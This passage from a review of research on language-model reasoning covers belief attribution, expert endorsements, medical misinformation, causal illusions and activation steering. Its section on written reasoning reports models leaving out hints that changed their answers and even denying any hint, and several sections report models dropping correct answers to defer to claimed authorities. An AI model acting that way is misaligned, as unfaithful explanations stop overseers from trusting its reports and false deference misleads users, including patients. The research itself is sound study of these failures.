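| I believe that p | False | No | No | Yes |
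| I seriously doubt that p | True | Yes | No | Yes |
| I seriously doubt that p | False | No | Yes | Yes |

The models scored 54.4% on doubts about true claims and 69.1% on doubts about false claims, apparently because they judged whether the doubt was justified. If they had answered "Is p true?" instead, they would have done better on doubts about true claims.

A weakness of the instruction experiment is that "yes" is always correct, so an instruction that merely made models more inclined to agree would also raise their scores. Asking "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?" would expose this, and Nguyen and Salim suggest such questions for future work. Even when told not to fact-check, the models got about a fifth of the "I believe" questions wrong.

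Correcting a user is often helpful. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the management researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré objects only to a "premature fact check" and recommends acknowledging the belief first. In conversation, a model can acknowledge a belief and correct it in one sentence, but in a multiple-choice format it has to pick one.

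KaBLE also tests whether models understand that knowledge implies truth. According to Dolan, they rarely noticed the contradiction when someone claimed to "know" something false. They either tried to verify the claim or rejected it. On nested statements such as "James knows that Mary knows that p", some models did well, but their reasoning was inconsistent. Sometimes they inferred p from Mary's knowledge of it, and sometimes they dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. When p is a familiar fact, a model can get the right answer by recalling p, without relying on the word "know".

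KaBLE's third-person questions are easy because each belief is stated outright. Inferring a belief from events is harder. One test covers who knows what in a conversation and gives credit only if the model answers every version of a question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 on it in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5, which has since been superseded, and 87.5 for people. The verb can also be a cue. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open models, found that both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily after "John thinks" than after a description of where John looks.

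### What an assertion commits a speaker to

What a person says counts as evidence only if the person vouches for it. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, and the rest of the sentence denies that belief.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences of this kind in October 2026 and asked whether what the speaker, Robin, had said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added "but I don't believe that". This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud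 doesn't commit Robin to it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and by 40 points with it off. For ordinary sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most models therefore responded to the difference between asserting something and reciting it.

They may still have been applying a rule they had read about. In their written reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. To find out whether the models reason about speakers, Zheng and colleagues compared what each model would say in a given situation with how it interpreted the same words from someone else. A listener who reasons about the speaker works backwards from the speaker's choices:

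L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in situation s says u, P(s) is the prior probability of s, and L(s | u) is the probability the listener should assign to s after hearing u. If no speaker in s would say u, then S(u | s) is zero and the listener should rule s out.

The models did not follow this rule. Answering as a speaker whose evidence shows that it is raining but who believes it is not, they would say only that it is not raining. But when given the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", they judged that such a speaker could say it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The mismatch is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a good listener predicts how other people talk, and other people may not talk like the model.

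### An expert's endorsement

If an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, its value as evidence depends on how good the speaker's grounds are. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested how models respond to differences in a speaker's expertise. In January 2026, they gave multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine to 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each question had nine versions, one with no endorsement and eight ending with a line stating that a person "thinks the answer is" one of the options. The person had one of four levels of expertise and endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one.

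Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. This is the small 8-billion-parameter version, not the large model in the KaBLE study. It scored 54.3% without an endorsement, and adding the published changes to that figure gives the following accuracies.

| Who endorses an answer | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
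| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The effect grows with expertise in both columns, mostly at the last step, from resident to physician. The model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Only the person's title differs between the rows, so the title must have changed the answers.

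The top row is the strangest because the model did better when the first-year student was wrong than when the student was right. Mammen and colleagues describe the gain from the student's correct endorsement as near zero, but their results table shows a loss of 12.7 points. The model seems to have treated the student's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer. Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern on these questions, scoring 58.5% when the student was right and 70.4% when the student was wrong. Beginners in exam questions and teaching stories are often included to make the mistake, and the models may have learned this.

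Qwen's results also show that the questions without an endorsement are a poor baseline. It scored 52.3% on them, but 18 points higher when a student endorsed a wrong answer. The added line must change something besides the evidence, perhaps how the model handles the answer format. Comparing one endorser with another avoids this problem.

Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, before it could write any reasoning. Their finding that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others therefore doesn't show that a chain of thought fails to help. The models also didn't commit to an answer before seeing the endorsement, so we can't say that they abandoned an earlier conclusion.

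### False advice in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test of medical claims in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts. Physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used 140 false claims from social media and a set of invented cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so the task was fact-checking, unlike in KaBLE.

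Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but 8.9% of those from Reddit. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that how a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct.

But the notes and the posts contained different claims. One false note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and another said to avoid citrus before laboratory tests. The social media claims included one about rectal garlic. Models may reject the garlic claim because it is absurd, or because their training data included articles debunking it, rather than because it appeared on Reddit. Measuring the effect of the source would require putting the garlic claim in a discharge note and the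 cold milk advice in a Reddit post.

A cleaner comparison adds an endorsement to the same claim. When the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, models accepted more false claims from the discharge notes and the invented cases, but not noticeably more from social media. Saying that many people supported the claim instead cut overall acceptance from almost a third to about an eighth. Models may treat "many people believe" as a warning because the phrase often introduces a myth.

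GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted over 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Medically tuned models did consistently worse than general ones, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. However, every text contained a false claim, so a model that flagged everything would look perfect. One medical model scored 0% because it refused to answer nearly every prompt.

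The model may accept the note's advice about cold milk simply because it does not know that the advice is wrong. Accepting it is not deference to assertion in the strict sense, since nothing else in the note counts against it. A knowledge probe, such as asking about cold milk without the note, would show whether the note made the model overlook something it knew.

### Stored knowledge against the premise

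Models can also disregard the premise and answer "entailment" because they already treat the hypothesis as true, a tendency called attestation bias. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* demonstrated it in 2023 on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Its random-premise test kept the hypothesis and the names in the premise but replaced the rest of the premise. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that hypothesis.

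They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. With random premises, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.9 to 2.2 times as often when they considered the hypothesis true. About 10% of the random premises actually entailed the hypothesis, too few to easily explain a twofold difference.

Changing the names also had a large effect. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other exporter and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of entailments with the original names but only 55.3% after the researchers substituted other well-known ones. The substitution would not have affected a model that relied only on the meaning of "exports tons of".

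In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (August 2024), Liu, Li and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. They divided 1,784 pairs by whether the correct label agreed with the model's judgement of the hypothesis. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering "entailment", both models scored above 80 when the label agreed and almost exactly 0 when it did not.

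Their remedy uses the bias. The model rewrites the premise, usually about ten times, changing the names to make it true, and then judges whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis. If the premises are true and the inference is valid, the hypotheses are also true, so a model that checks only whether the hypotheses are true will still tend to answer correctly. Averaging these judgements raised Llama 3's score from 0 to 24 on the pairs where the bias gives the wrong answer, but lowered it from 81 to 70 on the others.

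The four models in the 2025 test on mathematical pairs showed almost no sign of attestation bias. But *GMTW-Ro*, a 2026 benchmark of tasks in Romanian, found that models answered readily when the supplied text agreed with their stored knowledge and struggled when it was written to contradict that knowledge. Neither study repeats the original test with everyday sentences, so how strong the bias is in current models remains uncertain.

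### Following the speaker or following memory

DeepSeek R1 makes both kinds of error. In KaBLE, it failed to confirm 86% of users' false beliefs. In the follow-up by Jullien and colleagues, it accepted a physician's diagnosis of a heart attack after writing that there was no cardiac evidence. Neither a general tendency to trust speakers nor a general tendency to rely on stored knowledge would alone produce both results. The tasks differ in what they require the model to do and in how stored knowledge can help.

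| Task | What the question is about | What the model may already know | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaBLE, first person | Whether the speaker believes p | Whether p is true | Judges p, or whether the speaker is right |
| Random premises | Whether the premise supports the hypothesis | Whether the hypothesis is true | Accepts a true hypothesis on irrelevant grounds |
| Endorsed exam answers | Which answer is correct | Often only a tentative answer | Follows a mistaken expert |
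| False advice in notes | Whether the advice is wrong | Perhaps little about that advice | Accepts it |
| Case file with contrary findings | What the evidence shows about one patient | How to read the findings, but nothing about the patient | Follows the physician |

The first four rows could all arise because a model mostly estimates how likely a claim is to be true, using whatever information it has, even when the question is about something else. A user's belief that humans use only 10% of their brains would then have little influence, because the model already gives that claim a very low probability. A physician's opinion would decide the answer to an exam question when the model's own estimate is uncertain. This would explain why larger models, which contain more factual knowledge, accept less false medical advice. It also predicts that an endorsement should matter less when the model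 is confident of its own answer, which researchers could check by sorting the exam questions by the model's confidence.

The account doesn't explain the answers on the case files. R1 accepted the heart attack even though its own assessment of the evidence went against that diagnosis. Similarly, the response to the urinary-infection item called the diagnosis reasonable on objective evidence but then answered "contradiction". In both cases, the model may have judged whether the text states the diagnosis, a mistake that resembles the constituent shortcut.

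Models don't always act on strong knowledge in other settings either. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study of medical requests, found that models went along with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to see the flaw. However, the user was asking the model to write something, and a model can comply without believing what it writes.

For now, the evidence fits at least two shortcuts better than one: judging whether a claim is true when the question is about something else, and treating a statement in the text as settled. We could describe all of this as models answering an easier question close to the one in the prompt, but that explains very little unless we can predict which question a model will substitute.

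### When following an expert is reasonable

Many of the answers that Mammen and colleagues count as authority bias are what a sensible reader would give. Suppose a question has four options. The model's own choice, A, has probability m of being right. An expert, who is right with probability e, chooses B. Assume that their errors are independent and equally likely to fall on any of the wrong options. The two possibilities to compare are:

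- A is right and the expert wrongly chose B: m × (1 − e)/3
- B is right and the expert chose it: (1 − m)/3 × e

B is more likely whenever e(1 − m) > m(1 − e), which simplifies to e > m. The model should switch to B if the expert is more reliable than it is.

DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of the MedQA questions right on its own. Assuming physicians get 90% right, when a physician disagrees with the model, the physician's answer has about an 83% chance of being correct and the model's about 11%, so the model should follow the physician. The researchers made half of the endorsements wrong, but the model received each question separately, so it had no evidence of this. Its reversal on the student's answers is harder to defend. A student who is right 40% of the time is less reliable than the model but still better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, so the student's endorsement should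 make an answer slightly more likely to be correct.

The same reasoning would justify ignoring a professor's answer to a sum that the model can work out for itself. A model that answers immediately, as these models had to, loses the advantage of working out the answer first.

When a case file includes test results that contradict the physician's opinion, that opinion is no longer the only outside evidence. Suppose a physician records a patient's blood group as O, but two laboratory tests show A. Assume that O and A are the only possibilities and equally likely at first, that the physician's entry is right 95% of the time and each test 99% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability of these results is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000095 if the patient's group is O, and 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.049 if it is A. A is therefore over 500 times as likely as O, even though the physician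 is highly reliable. If both tests used the same tube of blood, and their errors come only from mislabelled tubes, they count as a single test and A is only about five times as likely.

A physician's opinion adds little if it rests on findings that the reader can also see, because counting both would count the same evidence twice. It adds much more when the physician knows something that the file leaves out. A physician who writes that the laboratory mixed up the samples gives the reader a reason to distrust the tests, but one who writes only "blood group O" does not.

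## Comparison with human reasoners

It helps to put a test's questions to people as well as models, because an answer that sensible people also give may not be an error. When people answer correctly, the error is peculiar to the model, as with the one-sided errors on HANS, the word-matching test. When people make the same error, there are two main explanations. Models may have picked up a human fallacy from their training text, or the question may be so unclear that people and models both answer a different one. Rewording the question can distinguish between these explanations, because a clearer question should remove errors caused by misunderstanding but not those caused by a fallacy.

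### The contingency judgement task

Psychologists have a standard test of whether people see causes where there are none. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, gave one version to 119 people online, who watched a machine 32 times. Each time, a light was on or off, and a fictional Mr X did or did not get an electric shock.

| | Shock | No shock | Share with a shock |
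|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 18 | 6 | 18 ÷ 24 = 75% |
| Light off | 6 | 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |

The contingency, ΔP, is the rate of the outcome with the supposed cause minus the rate without it:

ΔP = 18/24 − 6/8 = 0

Shocks were equally likely with or without the light, so nothing here suggests that the light causes them. But light and shock coincided 18 times, and someone who focuses mainly on those cases will see a connection. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality. Unlike the post hoc fallacy in fine-tuned models, it occurs even though people can see the comparison group.

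Participants gave the light an average rating of 56.8 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shock). A second group saw the same events but used a scale from −100 (definitely prevents shock) to 100, and their average was 39.3. The illusion still appeared on the two-sided scale, but the one-sided scale exaggerated it because it leaves no room for errors below zero and people tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

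Participants also underestimated how often shocks came with the light off. They estimated 44.8 shocks per 100 occasions with it off and 71.5 with it on, and only the second figure is about right. Given those estimates, it was reasonable to conclude that the light had an effect. Misjudged rates are not the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, light and shock each occurred half the time, and people learned both rates accurately but still rated the light as a cause.

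### Language models and useless medicines

Carro, Mester and colleagues adapted the task for three models in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (October 2025). They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. Each list was meant to have the same recovery rate with and without the treatment. Some treatments and illnesses had invented names, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", and some were identified only by letters. The other treatments were alternative therapies or established drugs. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and had to rate the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), without explaining its rating.

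| Model | Mean rating | Share of zero ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as some degree of illusion, which is slightly too strict. In their sample list, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated ones. With only six untreated patients, chance could easily hide a real effect. If a reader considers all recovery rates equally likely beforehand, treats the rating as extra recoveries per 100 patients, and counts any harm as zero, the average rating should be about 8. Every model's average was far higher, and small samples don't explain ratings that high.

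The scale may explain some of these ratings. Claude's median rating was 50, the midpoint, which a model might use to express uncertainty even though it is labelled "quite effective". Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values. GPT-4o-mini's 75.7 is harder to explain this way. Stored knowledge could justify a high rating for paracetamol against fever, whatever a few dozen records show, but the models rated invented treatments no lower than real ones.

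More seriously, no list described a treatment that worked. If GPT-4o-mini would give 75 to every drug, effective or not, its ratings don't depend on the records. Someone under the illusion of causality does use the records, but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The published figures also contain mistakes. A table accompanying the sample list gives the recovery rate as 80% in both groups, but the rate calculated from the list is 50%. The contingency is zero either way, but the difference matters because people's illusions grow stronger when the outcome is common. The means, medians and standard deviations for ten runs at temperature 1 match those for one run at temperature 0 to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

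The December 2024 version, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), also titled *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, was broader. It reported the contingency task from a single run, with nearly the same averages, and included two further tasks:

- *Headlines*: the models wrote headlines for 1,000 abstracts about coincidental correlations. As journalists, they made causal claims in 17.5% (Claude) to 35.4% (GPT-4o-mini) of them. An earlier study had found exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.
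- *Superstitions*: the models read testimony in which, for example, the bad luck began before the mirror broke, and then rated how likely the outcome was given the supposed cause. The averages ranged from 13.7 (Gemini) to 57.0 (GPT-4o-mini). This question doesn't isolate causation, because bad luck may be likely whether or not anyone breaks a mirror.

The later version drops both tasks and adds the repeated runs. It also replaces a statement that the contingency results resembled human ones with a statement that differences in method rule out a fair comparison with existing human data. The prompts imitate a human experiment by Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, but nobody gave the 1,000 lists to people. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's 76 and the 57 from Ng and colleagues' participants may not mean the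 model reasons worse, because those people watched lights and shocks one at a time, while the model read a complete list of patients.

### The same tasks for people and models

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) compared nine models with people on the same tasks, with 100 people per task. In the first task, participants read 26 statements about community A, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about community B, 9 of them favourable, and then chose which community to take a teammate from. The second task had the same design, but participants chose a company to invest in. The third described suggestive coincidences, such as a surge in a coworker's emails before a decision about a promotion, and asked how strongly the events were connected.

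| Measure | Neutral answer, according to the study | People | Average of the models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the community with fewer statements | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Connection between events, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models see illusory patterns more readily than people do. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. Favourable statements make up 18 of the 26 about community A and 9 of the 13 about community B, which is 69% for both, but there is more evidence about A. A reader who initially considered every share equally likely should expect (18 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 67.9% of A's future behaviour to be good, and (9 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 66.7% of B's. A perfectly rational participant would therefore choose A every time. The models' choices could be more lopsided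 than people's because the models choose the slightly better option more consistently.

A control condition partly answers this objection. When A's record was 16 good and 8 bad and B's was 9 good and 4 bad, B was slightly better even by this calculation, but the four models in this test chose B only 22% to 35% of the time. They may have preferred A because its larger record made it seem safer.

The third task is more convincing because people and models rated the same stories on the same scale, and most models rated the connection as stronger than people did. But the order of events still affected the models' ratings. When the promotion decision came before the emails, the average ratings of four models fell to between 2.55 and 2.67. Asking for a chain of thought narrowed the gap between models and people on this task from about 24% to 11%.

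### Two causes of one effect

Models don't always reason worse than people about causes. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 undergraduates on situations where two causes share an effect. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. There were 11 questions, such as how likely, from 0 to 100, one cause is given the effect and the other cause.

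If the effect is unknown, the causes should be independent, so learning that a society is urban shouldn't change the estimate of its religious interest. Once the effect is known, finding one cause should make the other less likely, which is called explaining away. For instance, if the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

People treated the independent causes as positively correlated, and they explained away only weakly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro changed their estimates in the wrong direction. These two weaker models also violated independence more than people did. GPT-4o treated the causes as slightly negatively correlated, and Claude 3 Opus came closest to the correct pattern.

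*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, February 2026), a follow-up, tested more than 20 models against the same human data and found that most respected independence and explained away more than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers when random strings replaced the variable names and irrelevant text filled out the prompt. Irrelevant text made other models less reliable, but a chain of thought often restored their performance.

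People's weak explaining away may not be a mistake, because the questions do not say whether other causes exist. The follow-up represents the possibilities with this formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if their cause is present and 0 if not. m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that an unmentioned cause produces the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time. The table shows how likely the first cause is to be present under two readings of the task.

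| What is known | Only the stated causes matter (m₁ = m₂ = 1, b = 0) | Other causes matter too (m₁ = m₂ = b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The effect occurred | 67% | 57% |
| The effect occurred, and the second cause was absent | 100% | 60% |
| The effect occurred, and the second cause was present | 50% | 54% |

The drop between the last two rows, which measures explaining away, is 50 points on the first reading and only 6 on the second. People's drop was about 10 points, which is consistent with sound reasoning by someone who allows for unmentioned causes. Dettki and colleagues found that most models relied more heavily on the stated causes than people did, and they accept that the prompts don't specify whether to consider other causes. So the models' more "correct" answers may partly reflect a narrower reading of the question.

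This doesn't explain why people treated the causes as going together. The wording may have contributed, because in the follow-up's prompt each cause can "independently bring about" the effect, and causes that act independently can still tend to occur together.

### Believable conclusions

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, they accept "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays" much more often than "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors", though both arguments are invalid for the same reason. Psychologists call such differences content effects.

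*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written problems. Both groups did well on simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and content had little influence. On syllogisms, both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

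The third problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. People often choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. People overall did no better than chance, but the slowest 15% beat chance when the rule described a realistic situation. Larger models generally did better than people and made different mistakes. They were less likely to choose the cards the rule mentions, and more likely to turn over a card like F, to which the rule does not apply.

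Among newer models, the strongest are barely affected by believability when judging syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* measured the gap in accuracy between items where validity and believability matched and items where they conflicted. The gap was below 2 percentage points for the four best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

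That large gap is probably not a content effect. The study counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and its published totals imply that 64 of the 82 matching items are invalid arguments, compared with 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would score 78% on the matching items and 26% on the conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The study had no human participants.

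Prior beliefs still affect some newer models when they have to revise a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in most of its tests, which included tests of GPT-5.1. On one set of updates, GPT-5-mini recognised in 95.4% of cases that new evidence weakened a conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer in only 20.3%. A model might do this because it is biased towards its first answer, or because it treats a weakened conclusion as one that may still be true.

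### Whether similar errors come from similar processes

Language models resemble people in some ways beyond overall accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues found that models and people tended to get the same individual syllogisms wrong, and that models were less confident on the ones that took people longer. Dettki and colleagues fitted a model of human reasoning to their 2025 data. In that model, a reasoner imagines possible situations one after another, starting with everything present or everything absent, and stops too early to correct for that starting point. This account described the answers of people and of three of the four language models (all but GPT-4o) better than correct probability calculations did.

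These results are suggestive, but a good fit to 11 questions does not show that a language model goes through these steps, because any process that treats causes as tending to occur together would produce similar answers. In the same study, the models' estimates of how strongly each cause acted depended much more on the subject matter than people's did, which suggests that the models used stored knowledge where people reasoned from the instructions. Models and people also made different mistakes on the card task, which is evidence against a shared process, although the mistakes depended somewhat on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers.

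Lampinen and colleagues point out that a shared bias could also have two origins. Models may copy faulty inferences from human writing, or people and models may separately learn that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps people in ordinary life and helps models predict ordinary text. Researchers could distinguish these origins by changing the training text, for instance by removing faulty arguments while keeping true statements about the world.

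An easier test for the illusion of causality would be to change the numbers. Swapping the 18 and the 2 in the table of lights and shocks gives a shock rate of 25% with the light on (2 of 8) and 25% with it off (6 of 24). The contingency is still zero, but light and shock now coincide only twice. People's ratings should fall, because their illusions are stronger when the cause and the outcome are both common. One possible reason, described in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, is that some people give too much weight to the occasions when both occur. If a model's ratings also fell, it might be giving too much weight to the same cases. If they stayed near 50, the rating scale would be the more likely explanation.

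## Evidence from inside the models

A shortcut and a misread question can produce the same answers. To learn more about what produces an answer, researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before answering, or change the numbers it computes internally and see whether the answer changes. Reading the reasoning is much easier but gives weak evidence.

### What a model writes before it answers

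DeepSeek R1's written reasoning about the heart attack case may not show why it chose its answer. The reasoning cites the physician's diagnosis, which suggests deference, but R1 could have favoured the diagnosis for another reason, perhaps because it came last in the text, and then written a reasonable-sounding justification. If R1 also accepted the same diagnosis from a hospital visitor, the physician's authority would not be needed to explain the answer, whatever reason R1 gave.

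Researchers have run many similar checks with hints. Turpin and colleagues argued in 2023 that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful, meaning they misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test on three small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then answered it again with a hint favouring a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the model switched to the hinted option, another model checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. For every model, question set and type of hint, at least 80% of these chains did not mention it.

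Models trained to reason step by step also leave hints out of their explanations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports cases in which such models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although a hint had changed their answer.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain can omit a hint and still be faithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer. When they replaced hint-omitting chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so those chains had contributed to the answer. They also sampled many chains per question, and for Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor came close to 90%. They report that their findings extend to larger models and reasoning models.

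The 90% figure could arise even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. In that case, someone who read a single chain would usually miss the hint.

R1's chain is different because it mentions the cue. Hint tests show that a cue's absence from the chain is poor evidence that the cue had no effect. To interpret R1's chain, we would need to know how often models mention a cue that had no effect, and hint tests do not measure that. Zaman and Srivastava note that a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached.

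Correct reasoning does not guarantee a matching answer either. In one example from *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), Gemma 2 9B answered a question about a man with type 1 diabetes who had gone three days without insulin. The model reasoned that his urine would be low in bicarbonate and chose the matching option. When the prompt added that a board-certified physician favoured option C, which lists high bicarbonate, the model reasoned in the same way but chose C.

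### From activations to a direction

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. It recalculates these numbers, called activations, in a series of layers and uses the final ones to predict the next token. An activation direction for a cue, such as a note from a verified source, takes three steps to find:

1. Run the model on many prompts with the cue and on the same prompts without it, and record the activations at one layer.
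2. Average each set, and subtract the average without the cue from the average with it.
3. Divide the result by its length. This gives a direction v of length 1.

Researchers can then add a multiple of v to the activations for a prompt that lacks the cue, to see whether the model behaves as if the cue were there. Or they can project v out of the activations for a prompt that has the cue:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

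Here h is the original activation, h·v measures how far it extends along v, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. Two prompts without the cue give (2, 3) and (4, 1), which average (3, 2). With the cue, they give (5, 8) and (7, 4), which average (6, 6). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and so v = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a new prompt that has the cue and an activation of (10, 5):

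h·v = 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10

h′ = (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

The new activation has no component along v, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. Adding 5v to (3, 2), the average activation without the cue, gives (6, 6), the average with the cue.

Projection sets the component along v to zero, whereas prompts without the cue average 3.4 (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8), so projection does not simply undo the cue. It may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and a change in the model's answer could come from that state. Experiments therefore need controls, such as removing a different direction from the same prompts.

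### Verified sources and users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used both operations to study deference. They asked eight models trivia questions with a right and a wrong option, then repeated the questions with a note attributing the wrong answer to "the verified source".

| Model | Correct without the note | Correct answers that the note flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 90.6% | 87.5% |
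| OLMo-3.1-32B | 46.8% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.1% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.9% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.9% | 0.6% |

In seven of the eight models, the note turned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers into incorrect ones. It had almost no effect on Gemini-3.1-Pro. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so many of OLMo-3.1's correct answers were probably guesses, and it is sensible to drop a guess when a verified source disagrees. Grok and GPT-5.4 were right more than 90% of the time without the note, so switching was not sensible for them unless they took "verified" to mean almost infallible.

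All five open models changed the fewest answers after the most hedged note and the most after the verified source. Qwen3.5, for example, correctly placed the French kings Louis IV and Louis V in the 10th century. It kept that answer when one source suggested the 11th and changed it only for a verified source.

Kumar and Chopra also tested a claim from the user, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong option. In most models, this had less effect than the verified source. The verified source raised Grok's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the verified source raised the rate by 34.5 points and the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

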